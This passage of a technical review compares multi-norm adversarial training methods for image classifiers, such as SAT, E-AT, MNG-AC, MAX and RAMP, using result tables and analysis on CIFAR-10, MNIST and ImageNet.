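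Based on the formula, Croce and Hein raised the training radii to 0.33 and 14, which increases the hull radius to about 2.16. They used these radii to fine-tune a model already trained on L2 attacks, which had 70.7% L2 accuracy and 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. After five epochs, its mean union accuracy was 56.2%, 2.3 points above SAT, and its L2 accuracy was still 65.9%.

The radii and the starting model changed together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The larger radii do not help on their own, since union accuracy fell when Croce and Hein trained from scratch with them. They suspect that the task had become too hard to learn.

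MNIST also violates the affine assumption. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained on L-infinity attacks had learned thresholds, with some units outputting zero until a pixel's value exceeds roughly the L-infinity radius. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker cannot activate these units. An L2 or L1 attacker can, by changing fewer pixels more strongly. But the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the loss is more like a step function than an affine one, and a gradient attack cannot use it to find which pixels to change.

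Tramèr and Boneh found the same thresholds in networks trained on all three attacks. One of their models seemed robust under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added gradient-free attacks. E-AT's L2 shortfall on MNIST could therefore come from the small hull, from thresholds that make the network far from affine, or from both, and Croce and Hein's results don't show which.

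### When an L2 shortfall lowers union accuracy

An L2 shortfall costs no union accuracy on images that already fail under another attack. Jiang and Singh tested E-AT on CIFAR-10 at four L2 radii, with the usual L1 and L-infinity radii. E-AT makes no use of the L2 radius in training, so the four models are in effect repetitions of the same training, tested with increasingly strong L2 attacks. The last two columns compare E-AT with RAMP, which trains on two norms and ties the predictions on them together:

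| L2 radius | L-infinity (E-AT) | L1 (E-AT) | L2 (E-AT) | Union (E-AT) | Union (RAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.3 | 52.9 | 75.6 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 1.0 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 44.1 |
| 1.5 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 37.1 |

As the L2 radius increases from 0.25 to 1.0, E-AT loses 28 points of L2 accuracy but only 0.2 points of union accuracy. At 1.5, L2 is the weakest norm, and union accuracy has dropped to the L2 accuracy. Linear interpolation between the L2 accuracies at 1.0 and 1.5 suggests that L2 accuracy falls below L-infinity accuracy at a radius of about 1.15. In the bell-curve example, the L2 attack becomes stronger than the L-infinity attack at a radius of about 1.4.

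This is the most direct check of the affine rule in these experiments. An L2 ball of radius 0.25 barely extends beyond the union of the other two balls, so 40.5% is close to the accuracy against L1 and L-infinity attacks alone. If many images withstood those two attacks but failed under L2, union accuracy would fall as the L2 radius rose to 0.61 and beyond. Union accuracy hardly changes up to a radius of 1.0, well past the radius that the theorem guarantees for affine classifiers. A stronger L2 attack might still succeed on some of these images.

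The hull may be only part of the explanation. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that, for most images, their multi-norm models withstood either every attack or none. On CIFAR-10, their MAX model averaged 64.1% accuracy over L1 and L-infinity and had 61.1% union accuracy, so few images failed under only one attack. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly in any norm. If so, most images that survive the L-infinity attack will also survive a moderately strong L2 attack, whether or not the network is close to affine.

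At an L2 radius of 1.5, leaving L2 attacks out of training clearly lowers union accuracy. MAX, which also trains on L2 attacks, reaches 35.6%, ten points more than E-AT, and RAMP reaches 37.1%. But their clean accuracy is lower, at 74.6% for MAX and 74.4% for RAMP against 83.5% for E-AT. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an L-infinity model instead, the gap in union accuracy was smaller, with E-AT at 31.5%, MAX at 36.6% and RAMP at 36.9%.

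The norm that a trainer can safely drop depends on the radii. Jiang and Singh choose RAMP's two training norms by comparing the volumes of the balls, and at an L2 radius of 1.5 they chose L2 and L-infinity instead of L1 and L-infinity. RAMP still has 51.1% accuracy under L1 attacks, close to E-AT's 52.9%. Training without L1 attacks may work here because the L2 ball is now large enough to contain any L1 perturbation of size 12 that spreads evenly over at least 64 values.

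With a small L-infinity radius, the hull also falls short of the L2 radius, but E-AT's L2 accuracy holds up. At 2/255 the hull radius is only about 0.31, against a test radius of 0.5:

| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| MAX | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |

E-AT, MAX and RAMP are all least accurate against L1 attacks, and each one's union accuracy equals its L1 accuracy. E-AT is slightly more accurate than MAX against L2 attacks. The bell-curve example gives the same order of damage here, with possible score drops of 44 for L1, 28 for L2 and 19 for L-infinity. E-AT has lower union accuracy than RAMP because its L1 accuracy is lower, so adding L2 attacks to its training would help only if they also raised its L1 accuracy. Fine-tuning shows the same pattern,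 with union accuracies of 57.9% for E-AT, 60.0% for MAX and 60.1% for RAMP.

L2 is never the weakest norm in the eight settings where Jiang and Singh changed the L1 or L-infinity radius. RAMP's union accuracy is 3.2 to 6.3 points higher than E-AT's when both train from scratch, and 1.3 to 3.3 points higher after fine-tuning. Some of this lead may come from a weak E-AT baseline. Jiang and Singh's E-AT runs at the usual training radii reach only 40.5% union accuracy with an L2 radius of 0.25, whereas Croce and Hein reported 42.4% with the harder radius of 0.5. This is probably because Croce and Hein kept the most robust version of each model from its training run, while Jiang and Singh kept the last.

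*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) improved RAMP's results slightly by adding a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. Union accuracy rose from 37.1% to 37.5% at the large L2 radius, and from 59.1% to 59.9% at the small L-infinity radius. In ordinary single-norm training, the penalty lengthens each epoch by about a fifth. The paper's figures for E-AT, MAX and RAMP match Jiang and Singh's to the decimal, so they appear to be copied and do not independently confirm those results.

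## Training from scratch with one attack per batch

MAX and MSD compute L2 attacks but hardly ever train on them. A method can use less computation by running one attack per batch and changing the norm from one batch to the next. Over an epoch, the network still trains on every kind of perturbation included in training, with about as much computation as training on one norm. SAT, E-AT and MNG-AC all work this way, but they choose the norm differently, and MNG-AC adds learned noise. On CIFAR-10, SAT and E-AT come within one to four points of MAX's union accuracy.

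### SAT: a random choice of three norms

Madaan, Shin and Hwang proposed stochastic adversarial training (SAT) in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2021). For each batch, SAT picks L1, L2 or L-infinity with equal probability, runs PGD in that norm only, and trains on the resulting examples. They conjectured that a network has to train against every threat model, but not against all of them in the same batch.

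SAT is a randomised version of AVG. Let *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*∞ be the weight gradients that the three attacks on a batch would give. AVG updates the weights with the mean of the three. SAT uses only one of them, *g*ₖ, chosen at random, but its expected update is the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \tfrac{1}{3}(g_1 + g_2 + g_\infty).$$

SAT's individual updates are noisier than AVG's, but a training run has thousands of them, so the two methods should produce similar networks. In two comparisons, AVG's two extra attacks per batch did not improve union accuracy. Croce and Hein (2022) trained a ResNet-18 that reached 40.4% with SAT and 40.1% with AVG. Madaan and colleagues used a larger network and other settings, and measured 35.0% with SAT and 34.1% with AVG. Training took 5.5 hours with SAT and 16.9 hours with AVG.

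SAT also needs the same amount of compute however many kinds of attack the trainer adds, while AVG needs more with each one. But SAT shares AVG's main weakness of giving every norm equal weight. The ResNet-18 trained with SAT has 68.0% accuracy under L2 attacks and only 40.7% under L-infinity attacks, even though each norm got a third of the batches.

### E-AT: two norms, weighted by their errors

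E-AT leaves out L2, for the geometric reasons given earlier, and chooses between L1 and L-infinity according to how badly the network is currently doing in each. Let *e*₁ and *e*∞ be the average shares of images that the network has misclassified in this epoch's L1 and L-infinity batches. The probability that the next batch gets an attack in norm *p* is

$$P(p) = \frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}.$$

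Computing these averages takes no extra attacks, because the trainer only counts mistakes on images it has already attacked. Croce and Hein reset both averages at every epoch, so the high error rates of early training don't affect later draws.

Suppose, with invented error rates, that this epoch has had 100 L-infinity batches with an average error of 60% and 80 L1 batches with an average error of 45%. The probability of an L-infinity attack is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.45), or 57.1%. The trainer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.31, which is below 0.571, so this batch gets an L-infinity attack. If the network then misclassifies 90 of the 128 attacked images, the L-infinity average rises to 60.1% and the probability to 57.2%. The L1 average doesn't change, because this batch had no L1 attack.

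E-AT weights the choice of attack because union accuracy depends mostly on the worst norm, but the weighting is mild. L-infinity would get three quarters of the batches only if its error were three times the L1 error, and networks trained from scratch never come close to that. An untrained network fails on nearly every image under either attack, so the split starts at about half and half. The finished ResNet-18 has test errors of 57% in L-infinity and 47% in L1, which would give L-infinity 55% of the batches. Errors on the training images will be lower, but unless their ratio is very different, E-AT from scratch chooses each attack about half the time.

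Croce and Hein found that alternating between the norms, or choosing one uniformly at random, already works well when training from scratch. They designed the weighting for short fine-tuning, where the starting model may be robust to attacks in one norm and have almost no robustness in the other.

### MNG-AC: how the noise generator works

Madaan and colleagues meant SAT to be one component of a larger method, Meta Noise Generator with Adversarial Consistency (MNG-AC). SAT attacks each image in a batch in only one norm. Each additional norm would require another attack of 10 or 20 steps, whereas a small generator network can produce a perturbed image in a single pass.

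They had two reasons to expect that noise could partly replace further attacks. First, random noise during training, as in dropout, was already known to help networks generalise to new images, and they hoped that noise learned for this purpose would help a network generalise from one attack to another. Second, they assumed that a classifier should classify all slightly altered versions of an image the same way. A noisy copy provides one more version to compare, even if the noise doesn't resemble any of the attacks.

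The generator is a convolutional network with four layers and a connection that carries the input straight to the output. Its input is a clean image *x* together with a list *z* of normally distributed random numbers, and its output is a perturbation of the same size as the image. The trainer adds this perturbation to the image and projects the sum onto the ball of whichever norm SAT drew for the batch:

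$$x^{\text{noise}} = \text{proj}_{B_k(x,\,\epsilon_k)}\big(x + g_\phi(z, x)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

φ stands for the generator's weights and *k* for the norm. In an L1 batch, the noisy copy therefore has the same L1 limit as the attacked copy. The random input gives an image different noise each time the image is used.

The classifier now produces three sets of class probabilities for each image, *p*ᶜ for the clean copy, *p*ᵃ for the attacked copy and *p*ⁿ for the noisy copy. Its loss is

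$$\ell(f_\theta(x^{\text{adv}}), y) + \frac{\beta}{3}\Big[D(p^c \,\|\, m) + D(p^a \,\|\, m) + D(p^n \,\|\, m)\Big],$$

where *m* is the mean of the three distributions and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The bracket is zero only if all three predictions are identical. The correct label *y* enters this loss only through the attacked copy.

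Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean copy, 0.4 on the attacked copy and 0.8 on the noisy copy (these numbers are also invented). The mean is 0.7, and the three divergences are 0.116, 0.192 and 0.026, which average 0.111. With β = 12, the value Madaan and colleagues used, the consistency term is 1.34. The ordinary loss on the attacked copy is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, so the consistency term is the larger part of the total loss. Increasing β raised union accuracy by about five points on each dataset and lowered clean accuracy by about three.

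### Training the generator by looking ahead

If the trainer rewarded the generator for fooling the classifier, it would only be building another attack. Madaan and colleagues instead train it to make noise that teaches the classifier to resist attacks. After attacking a batch and generating noise for it, the trainer does the following:

1. It takes a trial step with the classifier on the noisy images alone, which gives temporary weights

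$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;\, x^{\text{noise}}).$$

2. It tests these temporary weights on the attacked images and changes the generator to make that loss smaller:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi\, \ell(\hat\theta;\, x^{\text{adv}}).$$

3. It discards the temporary weights, generates new noise with the improved generator, and updates the original weights θ with the full loss.

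The generator update works because the temporary weights depend on the noise, and the noise depends on φ. For a small learning rate α, the loss it minimises is approximately

$$\ell(\hat\theta;\, x^{\text{adv}}) \approx \ell(\theta;\, x^{\text{adv}}) - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, x^{\text{adv}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, x^{\text{noise}}).$$

Only the last factor depends on the generator. The generator therefore improves when training on its noise pushes the classifier's weights in the same direction as training on attacked images would. It learns to make noise that can replace attacks in training and takes less compute to produce, whether or not the noise looks like an attack.

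Optimizing the generator exactly would require retraining the classifier for every candidate generator, which is far too slow, so Madaan and colleagues used the one-step approximation from earlier work on meta-learning.

The approximation also suggests a possible weakness. Within a batch, the generator learns to imitate an attack that the trainer has already run. It can compensate for the two norms not attacked in that batch only through what it has retained from other batches, and the projection then forces its noise into the current norm's ball. Experiments are therefore needed to measure any benefit from the generator.

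### What Madaan and colleagues found

They tested MNG-AC on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes). For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they used a WideResNet-28-10 and radii of 8/255 in L-infinity, 128/255 in L2 and 2000/255 in L1. That L1 radius is about 7.8, well below the usual 12. For Tiny-ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and radii of 4/255, 80/255 and 2000/255. All models had 30 epochs of training, with 10 attack steps in L2 and L-infinity and 20 in L1. The results are means of three runs, in percent, and "average" is the mean of the three robust accuracies:

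| Dataset | Method | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 86.0 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 84.2 | 39.9 | 57.9 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 82.7 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG-AC | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 57.2 | 41.4 |
| SVHN | AVG | 91.6 | 21.5 | 61.2 | 45.9 | 20.4 |
| SVHN | MAX | 86.9 | 28.8 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
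| SVHN | MSD | 81.8 | 34.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 34.1 |
| SVHN | MNG-AC | 92.6 | 34.2 | 71.3 | 57.4 | 34.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AVG | 56.0 | 23.7 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MAX | 53.5 | 29.8 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 29.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MSD | 53.0 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 29.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MNG-AC | 53.1 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Madaan and colleagues' claim that MNG-AC significantly outperforms the other methods holds for average accuracy on all three datasets, but not for union accuracy. MNG-AC's union accuracy is 1.3 points below MSD's on CIFAR-10, 1.7 below MAX's on Tiny-ImageNet, and level with MSD's on SVHN. Its averages are high because it does well against L1 and L2 attacks, which an attacker free to choose the norm would rarely use.

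Its best result is on SVHN, where it matches MSD's union accuracy with 92.6% clean accuracy against 81.8%. It also took about half as long to train as the multi-attack methods. The Tiny-ImageNet radii may leave little for any multi-norm method to gain, since the main results credit a model trained only on L-infinity with 29.4% union accuracy there. (The appendix gives 19.8% for the same entry, with no explanation.)

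Because MNG-AC takes relatively little compute to train with, Madaan and colleagues could combine it with a technique that adds unlabelled images to the training set. Union accuracy rose to 47.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on SVHN, although training then took about 80 hours.

They also measured what each part of the method contributes. In the middle rows of each group below, the consistency loss uses plain Gaussian noise in place of the generator's output:

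| Dataset | Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SAT | 86.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAT + consistency, plain noise | 80.3 | 40.6 | 62.0 | 40.6 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG-AC | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| SVHN | SAT | 92.3 | 26.2 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7.6 |
| SVHN | SAT + consistency, plain noise | 92.2 | 31.4 | 65.2 | 31.1 | 8.7 |
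| SVHN | MNG-AC | 92.6 | 34.2 | 71.3 | 34.2 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, MNG-AC's union accuracy is 6.4 points higher than SAT's. The consistency loss with plain noise accounts for 5.6 of those points, and the learned generator adds the other 0.8, which is about the standard deviation between runs (0.7). The generator's gain is clearer on SVHN, at 3.1 points. It improves L1 accuracy the most, by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on SVHN.

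Madaan and colleagues did not test a consistency loss on the clean and attacked copies alone, so we can't tell whether the noisy copy is needed.

### Better L1 attacks, for testing and for training

The L1 accuracies in these tables are probably too high. Madaan and colleagues used AutoAttack for L2 and L-infinity but older attacks for L1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that the standard L1 attacks were weak because they handled the limits on pixel values badly.

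Older versions of PGD first fit the perturbation into the L1 ball and then clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, which can waste part of the L1 budget. For example, if an attack tries to raise a value of 0.9 by 0.5, clipping reduces the change to 0.1 and leaves the other 0.4 of the budget unused. Croce and Hein derived an exact projection that respects both limits at once and takes about the same time to compute.

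The limits also affect how many values a step should change. Without them, the steepest L1 step puts the entire change into the one value with the largest gradient. When the limits apply, the best step for a random image and a radius of 12 changes more than 24 values on average. Croce and Hein's L1-APGD attack starts by changing many values and gradually changes fewer.

Croce and Hein tested the original MNG-AC model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L1 version of AutoAttack. At a radius of 12, its L1 accuracy was 51.9%, compared with the 55.0% reported by Madaan and colleagues. Two models by Maini and colleagues fell further below their reported accuracy, from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%. At a radius of 8, MNG-AC's accuracy was 60.6%, roughly five points below the 65.4% that its final paper gives for a radius of 7.8, although Croce and Hein may have tested a different copy of the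 model. Madaan and colleagues' conference slides list both the 55.0% and the 65.4%.

MNG-AC did fairly well in this re-test. The only model with higher L1 accuracy, at 60.3%, was one that Croce and Hein had trained on L1 attacks alone. Madaan and colleagues called that comparison "unfair" because their model had to resist three norms. Their objection is reasonable, since a model trained on a single norm should be more accurate in that norm. Weak L1 testing hardly affects MNG-AC's union accuracy, because the model is by far the least accurate against L-infinity attacks.

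Weak L1 attacks do more harm in training. A network trained only on ordinary L1 PGD tends to learn to resist only the perturbations that PGD finds. For example, the L1 baseline of Madaan and colleagues was more accurate under L1 PGD (93.9%) than on unmodified images (93.3%), but its accuracy under L2 attacks was 0%. Training with L1-APGD avoided this problem. Croce and Hein suspect that the problem arises because ordinary PGD always changes a similar number of values, so the network is never trained on the rest of the threat model, but they say they have no final explanation.

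### The 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10

A year later, Croce and Hein trained all these methods from scratch at the usual radii, including 12 for L1. Every attack had ten steps, except that MNG-AC ran on its original code. They trained a ResNet-18 for 80 epochs and kept its most robust version, and a WideResNet-28-10 for 30 epochs and kept the last. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs, in percent:

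| Network | Method | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AVG | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 40.8 ± 0.7 | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | SAT | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 40.4 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AT, uniform | 82.2 ± 1.8 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 53.6 ± 0.1 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AT | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 43.0 ± 0.9 | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 42.4 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 81.1 ± 1.1 | 44.9 ± 0.6 | 49.5 ± 1.2 | 43.9 ± 0.8 |
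| ResNet-18 | MAX | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 45.7 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 0.8 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| WideResNet | MNG-AC | 81.3 ± 0.3 | 43.5 ± 0.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 43.3 ± 0.7 |
| WideResNet | AVG | 82.5 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 1.1 | 55.0 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 1.1 |
| WideResNet | E-AT, uniform | 79.7 ± 0.2 | 45.4 ± 0.5 | 55.6 ± 0.5 | 45.1 ± 0.7 |
| WideResNet | SAT | 80.5 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 0.5 | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 45.7 ± 0.6 |
| WideResNet | E-AT | 79.9 ± 0.7 | 46.6 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.3 |
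| WideResNet | MSD | 80.6 ± 0.3 | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 51.7 ± 0.4 | 46.9 ± 0.1 |
| WideResNet | MAX | 79.9 ± 0.1 | 48.4 ± 0.7 | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 47.4 ± 0.8 |

E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's on the ResNet-18 and 1.0 point lower on the WideResNet. It is 2.0 points higher than SAT's on the ResNet-18 but only 0.7 points higher on the WideResNet. That 0.7-point difference is about the spread between SAT runs, and with three runs per method it could easily be chance.

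SAT and E-AT, which need less compute, had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained with APGD. AVG, MAX and MSD were trained with ordinary PGD and, for L1, with an older attack called SLIDE. This may partly explain the low L1 accuracy of MAX and MSD, and their lead might have been larger with APGD.

The training set-up matters about as much as the choice of method here. Croce and Hein tested the MSD model that Maini and colleagues had released and measured a union accuracy of 41.4%. When Croce and Hein retrained MSD with the same architecture, it reached 43.9%.

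Union accuracy is at most 1.7 points below L-infinity accuracy in the table, so L-infinity accuracy largely determines the ranking. On the ResNet-18, L-infinity accuracy rises with the share of training that uses L-infinity attacks. That share is a third for AVG and SAT, which reach about 41%, and roughly half for E-AT, which reaches 43%. It is 75% to 80% for MAX, judging by the counts described earlier, and MAX reaches 45.7%. A network trained only on L-infinity attacks reaches 48.1%.

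This suggests that E-AT might match MAX if it attacked in L-infinity more often than its rule allows. But MAX also picks the worst norm for each image, which no method with one attack per batch can do, and that may explain its lead instead. A run with a fixed L-infinity share of 75% would help separate these explanations, but Croce and Hein's comparison doesn't include one.

The WideResNet results fit the pattern less well. Uniform E-AT uses L-infinity attacks in half of the batches, compared with a third for SAT, yet its L-infinity accuracy is slightly lower (45.4% against 45.9%). On this network, leaving out L2 did not improve union accuracy by itself, and E-AT has a small lead over SAT only with the weighted draws.

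Weighting adds nothing on the ResNet-18 and 1.3 points on the WideResNet. The gain on MNIST was larger, but so was the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, the weighted draws probably differ little from a coin toss, so a gain of 1.3 points is surprisingly large, and some of it may be luck.

### Why MNG-AC fell below SAT

In its developers' own tests, MNG-AC had 41.4% union accuracy and SAT had 35.0%. In the 2022 comparison, on the same architecture, MNG-AC had 43.3% and SAT had 45.7%. Both scores rose even though the L1 radius was larger (12 instead of 7.8), but SAT's rose much more.

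Much of SAT's improvement probably comes from a change of loss. For the WideResNet, Croce and Hein used TRADES, which penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image and differences between predictions on the clean and attacked copies. TRADES is similar to MNG-AC's consistency loss without the noisy copy, and a consistency loss accounted for most of MNG-AC's advantage in the CIFAR-10 ablation. Clean accuracy is also consistent with this explanation. SAT's was 86.6% in the ablation and 80.3% once Madaan and colleagues added the consistency loss, close to the 80.5% of Croce and Hein's SAT.

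The stronger training attack may also have helped. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with the ordinary loss, but with APGD and a longer schedule, SAT still reached 40.4%. This is higher than Madaan and colleagues got from SAT on a much larger network.

MNG-AC had neither advantage. Croce and Hein ran the original code with the L1 radius set to 12 and increased the step size in proportion, by about half. The code released by Madaan and colleagues builds on that of Maini and colleagues, so its L1 attack is probably of the older kind. The accuracies don't support blaming this attack or its rescaled step for the poor result. MNG-AC has the highest L1 accuracy of all the multi-norm methods in the comparison, at 57.6%, and falls behind SAT only in L-infinity, by 2.4 points.

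The larger L1 radius could have caused this indirectly, by shifting some of the network's capacity from L-infinity robustness to L1 robustness. Ordinary PGD in L-infinity is a less likely cause, since MAX also used it and reached 48.4%.

Madaan and colleagues could reply that the comparison is between an improved SAT and an unimproved MNG-AC. They chose β, the learning rate and the step sizes for a smaller L1 radius, and nobody retuned them for the larger one used here. They could also point out that MNG-AC nearly matches SAT in average robust accuracy (56.0% against 56.2%) and has slightly higher clean accuracy, and that Croce and Hein left out SVHN, where the generator had helped most.

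The point about tuning is reasonable, but the defence based on average accuracy is weaker because an attacker can choose the norm. If SAT with a standard loss already gets most of what the consistency term provides, only the generator's own benefit can justify its extra computation, and even the original ablation did not clearly show enough benefit on CIFAR-10. The direct test, which neither group reports, would train MNG-AC and SAT with APGD, give SAT the same consistency loss on its clean and attacked copies, and tune both at a radius of 12.

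## Brief fine-tuning of single-norm robust models

With one attack per batch, an epoch takes no longer than in single-norm training, but a full run still takes dozens of epochs. An epoch with extra training data takes more than 10,000 seconds for the largest network that Croce and Hein used, a WideResNet-70-16, so 80 epochs of E-AT would take over nine days. Other groups have already trained large models to be robust in one norm and published the weights. Croce and Hein found that fine-tuning such a model for only three epochs on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, makes it robust in all three norms.

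### The recipe

The trainer loads the published model and continues training it with E-AT, including its weighted choice of attack. The settings are close to those for full training, apart from the learning rate, which falls quickly:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 epochs | 1 epoch |
| Weight updates | about 1,170 | about 5,000 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better | 0.01 (0.0005 for one transformer) |
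| Tenfold cuts | at each new epoch | after each third of the run |
| APGD steps in L-infinity | 10 | 5 |
| APGD steps in L1 | 10 | 15 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 (192 for two networks) |

Some of the CIFAR-10 models had originally been trained on extra images. To fine-tune these, Croce and Hein drew half of each batch from a public set of 500,000 extra images and counted one pass through CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images as an epoch. Three epochs therefore use at most 150,000 of the extra images and require twice as many weight updates as listed in the table.

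Fine-tuning the ResNet-18 takes 160 seconds per epoch, or eight minutes in all. On ImageNet, the single epoch of fine-tuning takes about 13.5 hours, compared with 6 hours for an epoch of L-infinity training and 20 for L1.

### Five methods, three starting points

Any multi-norm method can do the fine-tuning. Croce and Hein tried five of them on ResNet-18 models trained on L-infinity, L2 or L1, for three epochs each. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10, with means and standard deviations over five seeds, next to the results of full training from scratch (all values are percentages):

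| Method | From L-infinity | From L2 | From L1 | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 | |
| SAT | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 0.6 | 40.4 ± 0.7 |
| AVG | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 0.4 | 38.5 ± 0.5 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
| MAX | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 40.0 ± 0.3 | 41.5 ± 0.4 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| MSD | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 39.0 ± 0.5 | 41.5 ± 0.5 | 43.9 ± 0.8 |
| E-AT, uniform | 42.2 ± 0.3 | 38.9 ± 0.8 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
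| E-AT | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 39.4 ± 0.7 | 40.3 ± 0.3 | 42.4 ± 0.7 |

Fine-tuning the L-infinity model with E-AT for three epochs comes within 0.2 points of training from scratch for 80 epochs. SAT and AVG do slightly better than they did from scratch, while MAX and MSD lose one to two points. E-AT ties with MAX but uses about a third of the compute per epoch. For each starting norm, all seeds fine-tune the same model, so the standard deviations don't include variation from training that model.

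The L-infinity model is the best starting point because L-infinity is the hardest norm at these radii, and three epochs of fine-tuning are too few to remove the effects of earlier training. After E-AT, the model first trained on L-infinity has 44.3% L-infinity accuracy, while the other two have less than 41%. The model first trained on L1 still has the highest L1 accuracy, at 55.3%, but this does little to raise its union accuracy.

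MAX slightly outperforms E-AT when starting from the L1 model (by 1.2 points) and perhaps from the L2 model (by 0.6 points), probably because it trains mostly on L-infinity attacks, which those two models need most. Favouring the weaker norm in E-AT helps for the same reason, adding 0.7 points from the L1 model. It makes no difference from the L-infinity model, where the rule initially favours L1 even though L-infinity ends up as the weakest norm.

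### Larger networks

Croce and Hein then applied three epochs of E-AT to some of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Each cell gives accuracy on 1,000 test images before and after fine-tuning:

| Network | Trained on | Extra data | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity | no | 50.9 → 46.0 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | L-infinity | no | 56.6 → 49.3 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
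| WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity | yes | 62.9 → 53.9 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L-infinity | yes | 65.6 → 54.3 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | no | 29.7 → 43.1 | 27.0 → 50.2 | 23.0 → 41.7 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2 | yes | 43.1 → 51.9 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |

The 51.2% was the best union accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. It took a little over eight hours of fine-tuning, on top of the original developers' training.

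The WideResNet-70-16 starts with 14.7 points more L-infinity accuracy than the ResNet-50, but after fine-tuning its lead in union accuracy is 7.8 points, about half as large. The loss in L-infinity accuracy also grows with the starting accuracy, from 4.9 to 11.3 points. The last three networks trained on L-infinity in the full comparison used extra data, so size alone does not explain their lead. A WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch with MAX, without extra data, reached 47.4%, less than 3 points below the fine-tuned one.

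Nobody had reported a multi-norm robust ImageNet model before. The table gives the results of one epoch of E-AT, again before and after. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of scanning it with filters as a ResNet does:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | L-infinity | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
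| ResNet-50 (Bai) | L-infinity | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S | L-infinity | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | L-infinity | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | L2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

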